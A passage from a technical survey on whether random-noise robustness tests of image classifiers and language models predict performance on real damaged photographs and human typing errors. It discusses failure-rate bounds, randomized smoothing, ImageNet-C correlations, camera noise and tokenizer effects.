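The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the general bound, $1-\alpha^{1/n}$ for $n$ trials and confidence $1-\alpha$, for medical studies in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. At 95% confidence, this is approximately $3/n$. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million draws without a failure.

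The bound applies only to the distribution the draws came from. A thousand draws around one photograph bound the failure rate for that photograph at that noise level. One draw for each of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs bounds the average failure rate across photographs, so one photograph in 400 could still fail every time. Neither bound applies to fog or to noise twice as strong.

A low failure rate under random noise does not rule out a nearby error. If the boundary were flat, a failure rate below 0.3% at $\sigma=0.1$ would put the nearest error at least 0.27 away. But the boundary may not be flat, and an error region can then be close to the image and still be too small for random noise to hit. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) argues that the errors attackers exploit must fill a very small volume, because otherwise a few random samples would find one.

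Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained a network on 66 million computer-drawn curves to tell whether a curve crosses itself, and it was right on 98.75% of test images. An attack that searched for a damaging change of length 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced this to 12.9%. Training on Gaussian noise with a typical length of 4.8 raised accuracy under the same attack to 92.8%, so noise training can remove many nearby errors. But the attack was still much more effective at causing errors than Gaussian noise of the same length. The benefit of noise training also shrank when the images had twice as many pixels along each side and the attack had the same strength per pixel, with the noise-trained network's accuracy at 88.5%.

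Random sampling can miss a failure even with billions of draws. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) used a network with only six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network is small enough for formal proof, and earlier work had established that it could violate exactly 172 of 500 stated properties. With ten billion random draws per property, plain sampling found no violation for eight of those 172.

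Their alternative, adaptive multi-level splitting, scores each random input by how close it comes to a violation, keeps the worst tenth, and makes varied copies of those inputs that score at least as badly. Then it repeats the process with the new set. Each round reaches inputs about ten times rarer than the last, so six rounds reach events with a probability of about one in a million. The method found violations of all 172 properties, typically in about three seconds per run, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

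This method is much better for estimating the probability of rare failures that arise by chance, but it is less suitable against an attacker. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the dangerous inputs may have a probability below the method's cut-off, or even exactly zero, under the chosen noise.

### A quantile of error under noise

The bound for failure-free trials is no help when the network does make errors, as most do. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a measure for this case. They add Gaussian noise to the numerical inputs of a whole test set and record the network's error, $E_\epsilon$. This is the mean squared error for numerical predictions. For classifiers it is a Brier score, which compares the predicted probabilities with the correct answer and runs from 0 to 1. The network's robustness at noise level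 $\sigma$ is

$$\rho(\sigma,\alpha)=\min\{\theta:\mathbb{P}(E_\epsilon\le\theta)\ge1-\alpha\}.$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, a network is called $\theta$-robust if its error does not exceed $\theta$ in 95% of noisy runs, so a lower $\theta$ is better. To estimate $\theta$, the tester repeats the run many times with new noise and takes the 95th percentile of the errors. This estimate has its own margin of error, so a cautious tester could instead use the largest error from 59 runs, which is at or above the true 95th percentile with 95% confidence because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 5%.

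A network that predicts heart disease has a Brier score of 0.106 on clean data. When the noise in each measurement is as large as that measurement's normal spread ($\sigma=1$), $\theta$ is about 0.205. A hospital could compare $\theta$ with a limit set beforehand. But the 95% applies to repeated noise on the same patients, not to new patients. And because the score averages over everyone in the test set, it can hide a very bad prediction for one person.

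Levene and Harris divide $\theta$ by the clean error and plot the result against $\sigma$ to get a robustness curve. On five data sets, the curves closely follow a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve often used to describe growth. Error rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. They also derive an index from 0 to 1 for comparing the curves, with higher values meant to indicate more robustness. These are their results with noise in all numerical inputs:

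| Data set | Noise level at which $\theta$ is twice the clean error | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths by year | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | above 1 | 0.28 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The index gives its best score to the network whose error doubles first. It rescales each curve to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, which removes the difference in where they level off, at about 242 times the clean error for cancer deaths and about 2.2 times for heart disease. The doubling point is not ideal either, since a very small clean error is easy to double. The curve itself, printed next to the clean error, is more informative than either number.

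The tests are also small. The cancer and flu data sets have 31 entries each, and the researchers tested the network for each on its training data. These limits don't affect the definition of $\theta$, but testing the claim that robustness curves generally follow a Gompertz function requires larger networks and more data.

### A guaranteed radius for a majority vote

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn noisy trials into a guarantee against worst-case changes. They do it by replacing the network with a different classifier. Given an image $x$, the new classifier runs the original network $f$ on many noisy copies and returns the most common label:

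$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\epsilon)=c\big).$$

Suppose there are two labels, and $f$ gives label A to a share $p$ of the noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. Then $g$ returns A for every image within a distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of $x$. With a 99% vote at $\sigma=0.25$, the radius is $0.25\times2.33=0.58$.

The proof looks for the network that would do worst. Shift the image by $\delta$, and consider every network that gives label A to a share $p$ of the noisy copies of the original. The one that loses the most votes after the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Its share of votes for A falls to

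$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|/\sigma\big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\delta$ is shorter than $R$. Since the worst network keeps its majority, all the others do too.

The radius is again the flat-boundary distance, with $\mu=1-p$. This distance is a proven minimum for the vote, whereas for the original network it was an estimate that could be too high or too low. The guarantee holds even if the original network has an error 0.01 away from $x$, because a tiny error region changes very few of the votes. It does not apply to a single run of the original network on the image.

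In practice, testers cannot calculate $p$ exactly, so they estimate it from a sample and use a lower confidence limit. If 990 of 1,000 noisy copies get label A, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 97.6%, and the radius shrinks from 0.58 to 0.49. If all 1,000 copies get label A, the radius is 0.62, and even with 100,000 copies that all agree, it is only 0.95. If the lower limit is not above one half, the procedure gives no answer.

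On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images, 100,000 draws per photograph and 99.9% confidence. The last column counts a photograph only if the vote is correct and its guaranteed radius is at least the one listed in that row:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Correct on clean images | Radius | Correct with guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
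| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 labels about 76% of clean images correctly, so the guarantee lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks. Certifying one photograph also took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. Predicting a label from 100 noisy copies without certifying it took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure returned no label for 12% of photographs. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%.

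These radii are also small compared with ordinary damage. A change of length 1.0 could alter 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, spread over the roughly 150,000 values of a 224×224 colour image, has a length of about 31. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover that noise, let alone fog or blur, and a tester still has to measure the voting classifier's accuracy on each. Other kinds of random change can also support guarantees. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) sets out a general form that doesn't depend on Gaussian noise.

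The guarantee holds only if the product uses the vote, with the same network and noise level as in the certification. If the product runs the network only once per image to save time, the certified radius no longer applies.

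## Whether pixel-noise scores predict results on real images

A pixel-noise test adds random numbers to a finished photograph. Camera noise arises earlier, in the sensor, and software then changes it before saving the file. A network could therefore handle one kind well and the other badly. Researchers have mostly looked for such a gap by testing many models on artificially damaged images and real ones, then checking whether the same models do well on both.

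### From the sensor to the saved file

Each pixel of a sensor collects electrons freed by incoming light. If a pixel collects $N$ electrons on average, the count varies from one exposure to the next with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$. The electronics add more noise, perhaps 3 electrons. A bright pixel with 10,000 electrons has noise of about 100 electrons, or 1% of its signal, and a dark pixel with 100 electrons has noise of 10.4, or about 10%.

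The camera's software then lightens the dark areas, using a curve close to a square root. If $N_{\max}$ is the count at full brightness, the finished brightness is roughly $\sqrt{N/N_{\max}}$, and its standard deviation is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{N\,N_{\max}}}\cdot\sqrt{N}=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{N_{\max}}}.$$

Since $N$ cancels, this step leaves about the same noise in bright and dark areas, except in deep shadow, where electronic noise dominates. Gaussian noise of constant strength is therefore a better imitation of camera noise than the sensor's physics suggests. ImageNet-C's shot noise, which is stronger in the bright parts of the finished image, may be a worse one. With 10,000 electrons at full brightness, the formula gives a noise level of 0.005. The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, 0.08, corresponds to only about 39 electrons, which means a very dark scene.

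Later steps give camera noise a structure that the test noise lacks. Most sensors record one colour per pixel, and the software fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, so nearby pixels share some of their noise. Denoising makes them share more. If the software replaces each pixel with the average of a 3×3 block, the noise falls to a third, but adjacent pixels have six of their nine source values in common, so their noise has a correlation of 0.67. This correlation turns fine grain into faint blotches. JPEG compression then removes some of the remaining grain and can add its own patterns.

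ImageNet-C adds noise after shrinking each photograph to the size that networks use. Shrinking a 12-megapixel photograph to a height of 256 pixels averages about 137 original pixels into each new one, which reduces independent noise by a factor of nearly 12. The original would need noise of about 0.94, almost the whole range from black to white, for noise of 0.08 to remain after shrinking. ImageNet-C's noise is therefore a more plausible model of the noise in a small or heavily cropped picture than in a whole photograph from a modern phone, although shrinking reduces blotchy noise less than this calculation assumes.

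Some studies simulate cameras more faithfully. *SNIC* (2025) synthesises noisy images from a camera's calibration, and other researchers model lenses, sensors and in-camera processing. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes that such studies have a stronger causal basis than algorithmic corruptions, but usually lack a severity scale that matches the existing benchmarks. This makes it hard to tell which ImageNet-C severity, if any, corresponds to the images a given camera takes at night.

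### Separating robustness from accuracy

Even an unrealistic test could be useful if it ranked models correctly. To find out, researchers often calculate the correlation between two scores across a set of models. It is 1 if the scores rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. But a high correlation can be misleading, as these invented models show:

| Model | Clean images | Noisy images | Real photographs from a new source |
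|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| C | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| B, retrained with noise | 70% | 62% | 60% |

Across the four models, the correlation between the last two columns is 0.81. But noise training raised B's accuracy on noisy images by 12 points and did not improve its accuracy on the real photographs. The correlation comes from A, B and C, whose scores in both columns rise with clean accuracy. Someone choosing among these three could have used clean accuracy instead of the noise test.

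Effective robustness removes this influence. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, by Taori, Dave and colleagues, defines it as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is a model's clean accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted images, and $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same clean accuracy typically reach. In the table, ordinary models lose 20 points on noisy images and 10 on the real photographs. The retrained B therefore has an effective robustness of 62 − 50 = 12 points to noise and 60 − 60 = 0 to the new source. With real models, the researchers fit $\beta$ as a straight line after rescaling both accuracies, because accuracy cannot rise above 100%.

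A model with high effective robustness can still be a bad choice. Suppose a new training method lowers both of B's accuracies, to 60% on clean images and 55% on the real photographs. B's effective robustness is then +5, because ordinary models with 60% clean accuracy get only 50% on these photographs. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes, which is −5 here.

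### 204 models on real photographs

In 2020, Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Seven of their tests used unmodified images:

- ImageNetV2, new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure
- ObjectNet, photographs of objects in varied scenes
- single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust
- the same two collections again, scored on the worst of up to 20 similar frames near each chosen one
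- ImageNet-A, photographs selected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong.

They fitted the baseline to 78 models with ordinary training, then used the remaining models to calculate the correlation between effective robustness to artificial damage and effective robustness on each real test. The table shows these correlations, using the results from ImageNet-C's saved files for the three single types of damage.

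| Real test | Average of all corruptions | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.39 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.22 | −0.64 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.15 | −0.60 |
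| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

No artificial test in the study correlated highly with all seven tests on real images. Gaussian noise scores are nearly useless for predicting effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, but they predict quite well whether a model stays correct across similar video frames. Neighbouring frames differ only slightly, so this fits the view that noise tests measure how close a model's errors lie to the original image.

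Adversarially trained models may account for much of that link. They had high effective robustness on the worst-frame tests, averaging 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. But among the ResNet-50s, adversarial training lowered actual accuracy on that test by an average of 8.5 points. A model with a high noise score can therefore give more consistent answers but fewer correct ones.

Correlations also don't show what would happen if a developer trained for the test. Brightness has the highest correlation with ImageNetV2 in the table, but a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.28 on that dataset, close to the −0.36 of a comparable ordinary network. Training another ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise, contrast loss, motion blur and JPEG compression raised average accuracy under corruption from 42.1% to 51.8%. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.05, and its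 clean accuracy was 3.4 points lower than the ordinary network's.

The same network did better on single frames from YTBB-Robust, where it was 5.0 points more accurate than the ordinary network. Training on JPEG compression alone gave a gain of 6.3 points. The frames come from compressed YouTube videos, so the training damage may have resembled damage in the real images, but Taori and colleagues leave the reason open. They also found that DeepAugment combined with AugMix gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Training on artificial damage can therefore help with some real shifts, though it did little for ImageNetV2.

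The ImageNetV2 result is limited evidence for two reasons. First, effective robustness on that test varied little, from about −1.4 to 2.1 points. An accuracy of 65% on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so sampling error probably accounts for some of the variation and lowers the correlations. Second, ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs that are not unusually noisy. A noise test that fails to predict accuracy on these could still predict accuracy on noisy photographs, and none of the seven tests isolates sensor noise.

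The models tested are also old. In 2020, training on larger and more varied datasets helped most consistently, though the gains on most of the tests were small. CLIP's large advantage on sketches came later, and a new study with current models could find different correlations.

### Choosing the corruptions

An average may be poor because the corruptions were poorly chosen. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested this with 40 artificial corruptions. They sorted these into six categories using the overlapping score from their related work, so that training on one corruption tended to help with others in its category. Five roughly correspond to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour distortion, and the sixth is a mixture.

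They then randomly assembled thousands of small benchmarks and ran 21 models on them. For each benchmark, they correlated the models' accuracy losses on it with their losses on five real or hand-made image sets: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of sketches. Benchmarks with six corruptions from only two categories had an average correlation of 0.668. With one corruption from each of the six categories, the average rose to 0.716, and with three from each it reached 0.748. Unequal numbers of corruptions per category made predictions worse. In one series of 12-corruption benchmarks, the average fell from 0.740 to 0.680 as the imbalance grew.

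ImageNet-C averaged 0.702 on the same comparison, so a better selection raised the overall figure only modestly. The balanced benchmarks had a larger advantage on ImageNet-R, where they scored 0.707 and ImageNet-C scored 0.565. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C scored higher, at 0.857 compared with 0.785, and Laugros and colleagues could not explain this exception. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because with 21 models a single correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.38 to 0.87.

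ImageNet-C's correlation of 0.857 with ImageNetV2 is far above the 0.25 that Taori and colleagues found for their average of corruptions, probably in large part because the two groups measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss of accuracy, which depends on a model's clean accuracy. They describe their models' clean accuracies as comparable, but what appear to be the same or similar networks range from 62% to 84% in Taori and colleagues' results. More accurate networks also tend to lose less accuracy when images are corrupted. Averaged over the corruptions, an ordinary ResNet-50 with 76.1% clean accuracy lost 34.5 points, while a larger network trained on Instagram images, with 84.2%, lost 21.0. Losses on ImageNetV2 also shrink as clean accuracy rises, so the two losses would be correlated even if robustness to corruption had no effect of its own.

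This weakens the claim that corruption scores predict real results, but the comparison between selections is more reliable because all of them used the same models. It suggests that a benchmark of mostly noise and blur is a worse guide to varied real conditions than one that also includes spatial, lighting and colour changes.

### Real streets in bad weather

The best recent evidence in favour of corruption tests comes from driving images. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested semantic segmentation models, which assign a category such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. All the models had trained on Cityscapes, which contains street scenes in typical weather. For the real-world test, they used ACDC, which contains similar scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. For the artificial test, they applied the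 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to Cityscapes images, at severity 3 only.

They scored both tests by mean intersection over union. For each category, this divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area the two regions cover, and then averages over categories. These are the correlations across models:

| Artificial damage | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
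| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, though not for every type of damage. Each model's score on its worst corruption was a slightly better proxy than its average score across corruptions.

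The results for single corruptions show that a corruption named after a real condition may predict results in that condition poorly. Frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicted results in real fog better than artificial fog did. The standard fog corruption spreads a cloud pattern over the image without regard to distance, whereas real fog hides far objects more than near ones. The weak result for night is unsurprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter. A closer imitation of night would darken the image and add sensor noise and glare from headlights. The correlations are also imprecise, because the study lists only about 26 combinations of network design and feature extractor for Cityscapes. With so few models, the correlation for fog could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.65.

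The study doesn't report controlling for clean accuracy. If two scores are related only through clean accuracy, and all the relationships are linear, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with clean accuracy. Two correlations of 0.87 would therefore be enough to produce 0.759. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group with 76 segmentation models, found "some correlation" between clean performance and performance under the worst corruption. This makes clean accuracy a credible explanation for at least part of the ACDC result. Calculating effective robustness from the existing scores would be an easy way to find out how large a part.

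The ACDC result and the 2020 result can both be right because they measure different things. The ACDC correlation suggests that the model with the best average corruption score will probably do well in real bad weather. Taori and colleagues tested whether a model that does better on corruptions than its clean accuracy predicts also does better than predicted on real images. A developer deciding whether to add noise to the training images needs to know whether that is true, and a high correlation between scores that aren't adjusted for clean accuracy doesn't show it.

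The real images also differ, since ACDC contains weather that several of the corruptions imitate, while ImageNetV2 contains no particular damage. A corruption test should be more useful when the real damage resembles the artificial damage. Laugros and colleagues cite earlier work in which robustness to artificial blur strongly predicted robustness to real blur.

### What newer models find difficult

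Saxena and colleagues' 2026 benchmark doesn't include real damaged photographs, but it shows that noise scores are a poor guide to how models handle other everyday changes to an image. On MMBench, the strongest shot noise lowered scores by an average of 5.1 percentage points for the Qwen models and 5.6 for the Molmo models, compared with 12.4 for the InternVL models and 12.9 for Gemma. Enlarging the image by a factor of six lowered the scores of all nine main models by between 26 and 34 points. Molmo was among the best families under shot noise but lost the most under enlargement, at 33.5 points on average.

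At "high" severity, the benchmark's strongest level, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, which is between the two mildest levels in ImageNet-C. Shot noise at that level has a setting of 5, apparently equivalent to ImageNet-C's severity 4, so only the shot noise result is good evidence of resistance to heavy noise. The enlargement that lowered scores by up to 34 points was also the strongest of three levels. The mildest level, a factor of 1.5, lowered the Qwen models' scores by 2.3 points.

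Some mild changes were still harmful. The lightest glass blur, which slightly scrambles nearby pixels, did more damage than heavier glass blur. The Qwen models lost 7.0 points at the lowest severity and 4.1 at the highest. Turning the image upside down lowered the nine models' scores by 10.3 points on average, and mirroring it left to right lowered them by 6.9. Part of the loss from mirroring may come from the test itself, since mirroring changes the correct answer to questions about left and right. Heavy JPEG compression lowered the Qwen models' scores by only 0.3 points.

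Saxena and colleagues suggest that these models are sensitive to spatial changes because they process an image as a grid of small patches, and resampling disturbs the patterns within each patch. But enlarging an image doesn't normally remove information, and shrinking it to 15% of its size lowered the Qwen models' scores by only 4.9 points, while the enlargement lowered them by 28.7. The way a model's software crops or resizes very large inputs may therefore be part of the cause. That would matter as much in a product as a weakness in the network, because phones, websites and messaging apps often resize pictures.

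The closest evidence from 2026 on real low-quality photographs is indirect. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair noise and gaps in their internal representation of an image, and compared each with a matched model that had no such training. The tests included artificial noise at severity 5 and VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people, many of them blurred or badly framed.

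This table gives the gains from the new training, in percentage points, for the two models whose noise results the paper lists benchmark by benchmark. The first two columns of figures are averages over the same ten benchmarks:

| Model | Clean images | Severity-5 noise | VizWiz photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

Both models gained over a point more under noise than on clean images, but their gain on VizWiz was about the same as on clean images, so the extra robustness to noise did not carry over to these real photographs. That agrees with the 2020 findings, but this comparison covers only two models, the differences are small, and blur and bad framing are different problems from sensor noise. A third model, LLaVA with a different image encoder, improved by 3.4 points on VizWiz and by 2.4 points on the average clean score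 across those ten benchmarks.

### An experiment that could decide the question

A direct test would use pairs of photographs of the same object, taken with a camera on a tripod, one with a long exposure and the other with an exposure so short that the image is noisy. The framing and the correct answer would be the same in both. *SNIC* cites several collections of real noisy photographs, but they are meant for testing denoising software. Testing recognition would require a much wider variety of objects, several cameras, and people to confirm that the objects are still recognisable in the noisy versions.

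The team would also make two artificial noisy copies of each clean photograph, matching the noise strength to that of the real noisy photograph. They would make one by adding independent Gaussian noise to the finished image, as ImageNet-C does, and the other by adding realistic noise to the raw sensor data and then running the camera's own processing.

The models should include pairs that differ only in whether they were trained with noise, to test whether an improvement on the artificial copies causes an improvement on the real photographs. With 2,500 objects, and two models that differ in correctness on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.6 points, so a real gain of 2 points would be easy to detect. Detecting a correlation between effective robustness to artificial noise and to real noise would also take many models. If the true correlation were 0.5,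 about 29 unrelated models would give an 80% chance of detecting it, and related models would add less information.

If noise training helped about as much on the real photographs as on the ordinary artificial copies, the usual test would be a good substitute for testing on photographs from those cameras. If the gains on the real photographs matched only those on the copies with noise added to the sensor data, testers should add noise to the sensor data instead. If neither kind of copy predicted the real gains, the detailed simulation would also be missing something important about the camera, and developers would have to test on real noisy photographs.

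## Whether random characters predict results on real typing errors

A random character test turns "train" into "tr;in" or "tKain". People make different mistakes, such as hitting a neighbouring key, reversing two letters, leaving one out, or spelling a word the way it sounds. Random characters are a good substitute for these errors only if they lower accuracy by about as much and produce the same ranking of models. The accuracy loss and the ranking both depend partly on how software divides the text before a model processes it.

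### One wrong letter, several new tokens

Most language models read text as tokens, which are whole words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. Common words usually have their own token, but the tokenizer splits rare and misspelt words into pieces.

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) gives the example of "probable", which can be a single token or the two tokens "prob" and "able". Suppose a test replaces the first "b" with "K", and the longest pieces in the vocabulary that fit the result are "pro", "K" and "able". The tokenizer then splits "proKable" into those three tokens. Changing the single token "probable" into these three takes three edits (one replacement and two insertions), whereas deleting the whole word takes one.

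A character-level model has one token per character, so "proKable" differs from "probable" in one token out of eight. A byte-level model has one token per byte of stored text. The result is the same for plain English letters, which take one byte each, but a Korean syllable usually takes three. Many language models have a tokenizer that is called "byte-level" but joins bytes into longer pieces, so a typo still changes how it divides a word.

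Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, tested how much splitting words into pieces matters. They trained four networks with the same recipe to judge how similar two sentences are. Three used word pieces, and the fourth, CANINE, used single characters. When 10% of the characters were randomly replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score and the others kept 49% to 55%. When 10% of the words were deleted, all four kept 85% to 90%. CANINE's loss under character noise was therefore a little over a third smaller than the others', but most of the loss remained even without word pieces. The networks also differ in other ways, so word pieces may not explain the whole gap.

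Jain and colleagues kept the text the same and changed only how it was divided into tokens. OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, could usually still follow the task, but its success rate changed, most of all on programming problems. New token boundaries do some harm by themselves, but a typo also removes a letter the model could have used.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* includes a control for the extra length that typos add. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.4% on clean text, 68.6% with fillers such as "um", 66.2% with neutral padding, 64.2% with neighbouring-key errors and 68.2% with swapped letters. The swaps broke up the tokens as much as the neighbouring-key errors did but lowered the score much less. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so this comparison is weak evidence. An analysis of 4,160 examples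 provides better evidence. The more a typo had broken up the tokens, the more likely a correct answer was to become wrong, even after the researchers controlled for added length.

### Nine embedding models and 18 language models

Tao and colleagues' main experiment used nine embedding models. These turn a sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and search systems use them to match queries with documents. The score was the rank correlation between a model's similarity values and people's ratings of the same sentence pairs. If $s(\varepsilon)$ is the score when a share $\varepsilon$ of the characters or words has been damaged, the results roughly follow

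$$\frac{s(\varepsilon)}{s(0)}=e^{-k\varepsilon},$$

where a larger decay rate $k$ means a faster fall. At 10% damage, the lowest character rate gives $e^{-0.568}$, or 57%, and the highest gives $e^{-0.870}$, or 42%. The table compares these values with the measured scores:

| Damage | Decay rate $k$ | Score left at 10%, from the curve | Score left at 10%, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random character replacement | 5.68 to 8.70 | 42% to 57% | 51% to 63% |
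| Word deletion | 1.41 to 1.57 | 85% to 87% | 87% to 89% |

The curve covers damage up to 50% and fits the lower end less well, so it overstates the loss in score at 10%. The fitted rates still give a useful idea of scale, with a model losing half its score when 8% to 12% of characters are wrong or 44% to 49% of words are missing.

Tao and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much each corruption changes the tokens. At equal rates, character replacement changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as word deletion did. But replacing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words, while deleting 10% of words affects only 10%. One character replacement caused 2.7 to 3.7 token edits and one word deletion caused 1.0 to 1.7, a much smaller difference than the one at equal rates.

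The decay rates allow a fairer comparison. With $k=1.5$, deleting 41% of the words would leave $e^{-0.615}$, or 54%, of the score, which is within the range measured for 10% character noise. For these models, a random wrong character in a word seems to lower the score about as much as deleting the word.

The nine models also differed more under character noise, where their remaining scores at 10% damage spanned 12 points, compared with 2 points under word deletion. Variation between models was about half as large among those with the same tokenizer. A typo result for one embedding model therefore may not apply to another, especially one with a different tokenizer.

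Tao and colleagues measured how much noise changed the next-token probabilities of the 18 language models, which had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for no change to about 0.69. At 10% character noise, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.36 across the models. In the Qwen2.5 instruction-following series, it rose from 0.31 for the 3-billion-parameter version to 0.36 for the 72-billion one. The larger model didn't necessarily give more wrong answers, since predictions can change a lot while the most likely answer stays the same.

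Eight of these language models differed from each other about as much under neighbouring-key errors, swaps and scanning errors (such as "rn" for "m") as under random replacement. This is mildly encouraging for the random test, but it doesn't show that the same models do best under each kind of error, which someone choosing a model needs to know.

### Keyboard slips, swaps and human errors

Chan and colleagues tested GPT-2, an early language model, with random replacement and neighbouring-key errors at equal rates. They measured how much the generated text changed on a scale from 0 to 1. With 5% of characters damaged, the change was 0.54 for random characters and 0.51 for neighbouring keys. At 30%, it was 0.88 and 0.80. Random characters were more disruptive at both rates, but the difference was small at 5%, which is closer to ordinary typing.

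*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a more realistic typing simulator called MulTypo. It replaces, inserts, deletes and swaps characters according to each language's keyboard layout. It makes more errors in longer words and swaps only characters typed with different hands. Volunteers saw 15 sentences from MulTypo and 15 from a simpler program that made the same four kinds of edit but ignored the keyboard layout. In English, they judged an average of 10.0 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 from the simpler program.

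Models also performed better with MulTypo's errors than with the simpler program's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models' training text contained similar human typos. If so, familiarity complicates this test as it does image tests, but here it helps models handle the errors that matter in use. A test with arbitrary characters would then make models seem more fragile than they are.

Even MulTypo is an imitation. For actual human errors, the classic experiment is Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. They collected misspellings and their corrections from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, then put the misspellings into talks that three systems had to translate into English. The scores below are BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100:

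| Language and system | Clean | Swapped letters | Neighbouring key | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| German, char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| German, Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 10.7 |
| Czech, charCNN | 26.0 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.7 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Czech, Nematus | 29.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 11.9 |

Human errors appear least harmful in the table, but the three kinds of error were not applied to the same share of words. The program put a wrong key into every word and swapped letters in every word of at least four letters, while the lists of human errors covered only 40% of German words and 51% of Czech words. The table therefore can't show which kind of error does more harm per word.

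In German, artificial errors ranked the systems in the same order as human errors, with charCNN best and Nematus worst under all three kinds of damage. In Czech, neighbouring-key errors reversed the order found with human errors. The Czech human errors came from essays by non-native speakers and included wrong word endings and confused consonants, which slips of the finger rarely produce. The Czech scores for human errors differ by only 1.7 points, so chance may have contributed to the reversal.

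The two character-based systems, charCNN and char2char, also did badly. Access to individual letters evidently did not protect them when they were trained only on clean text.

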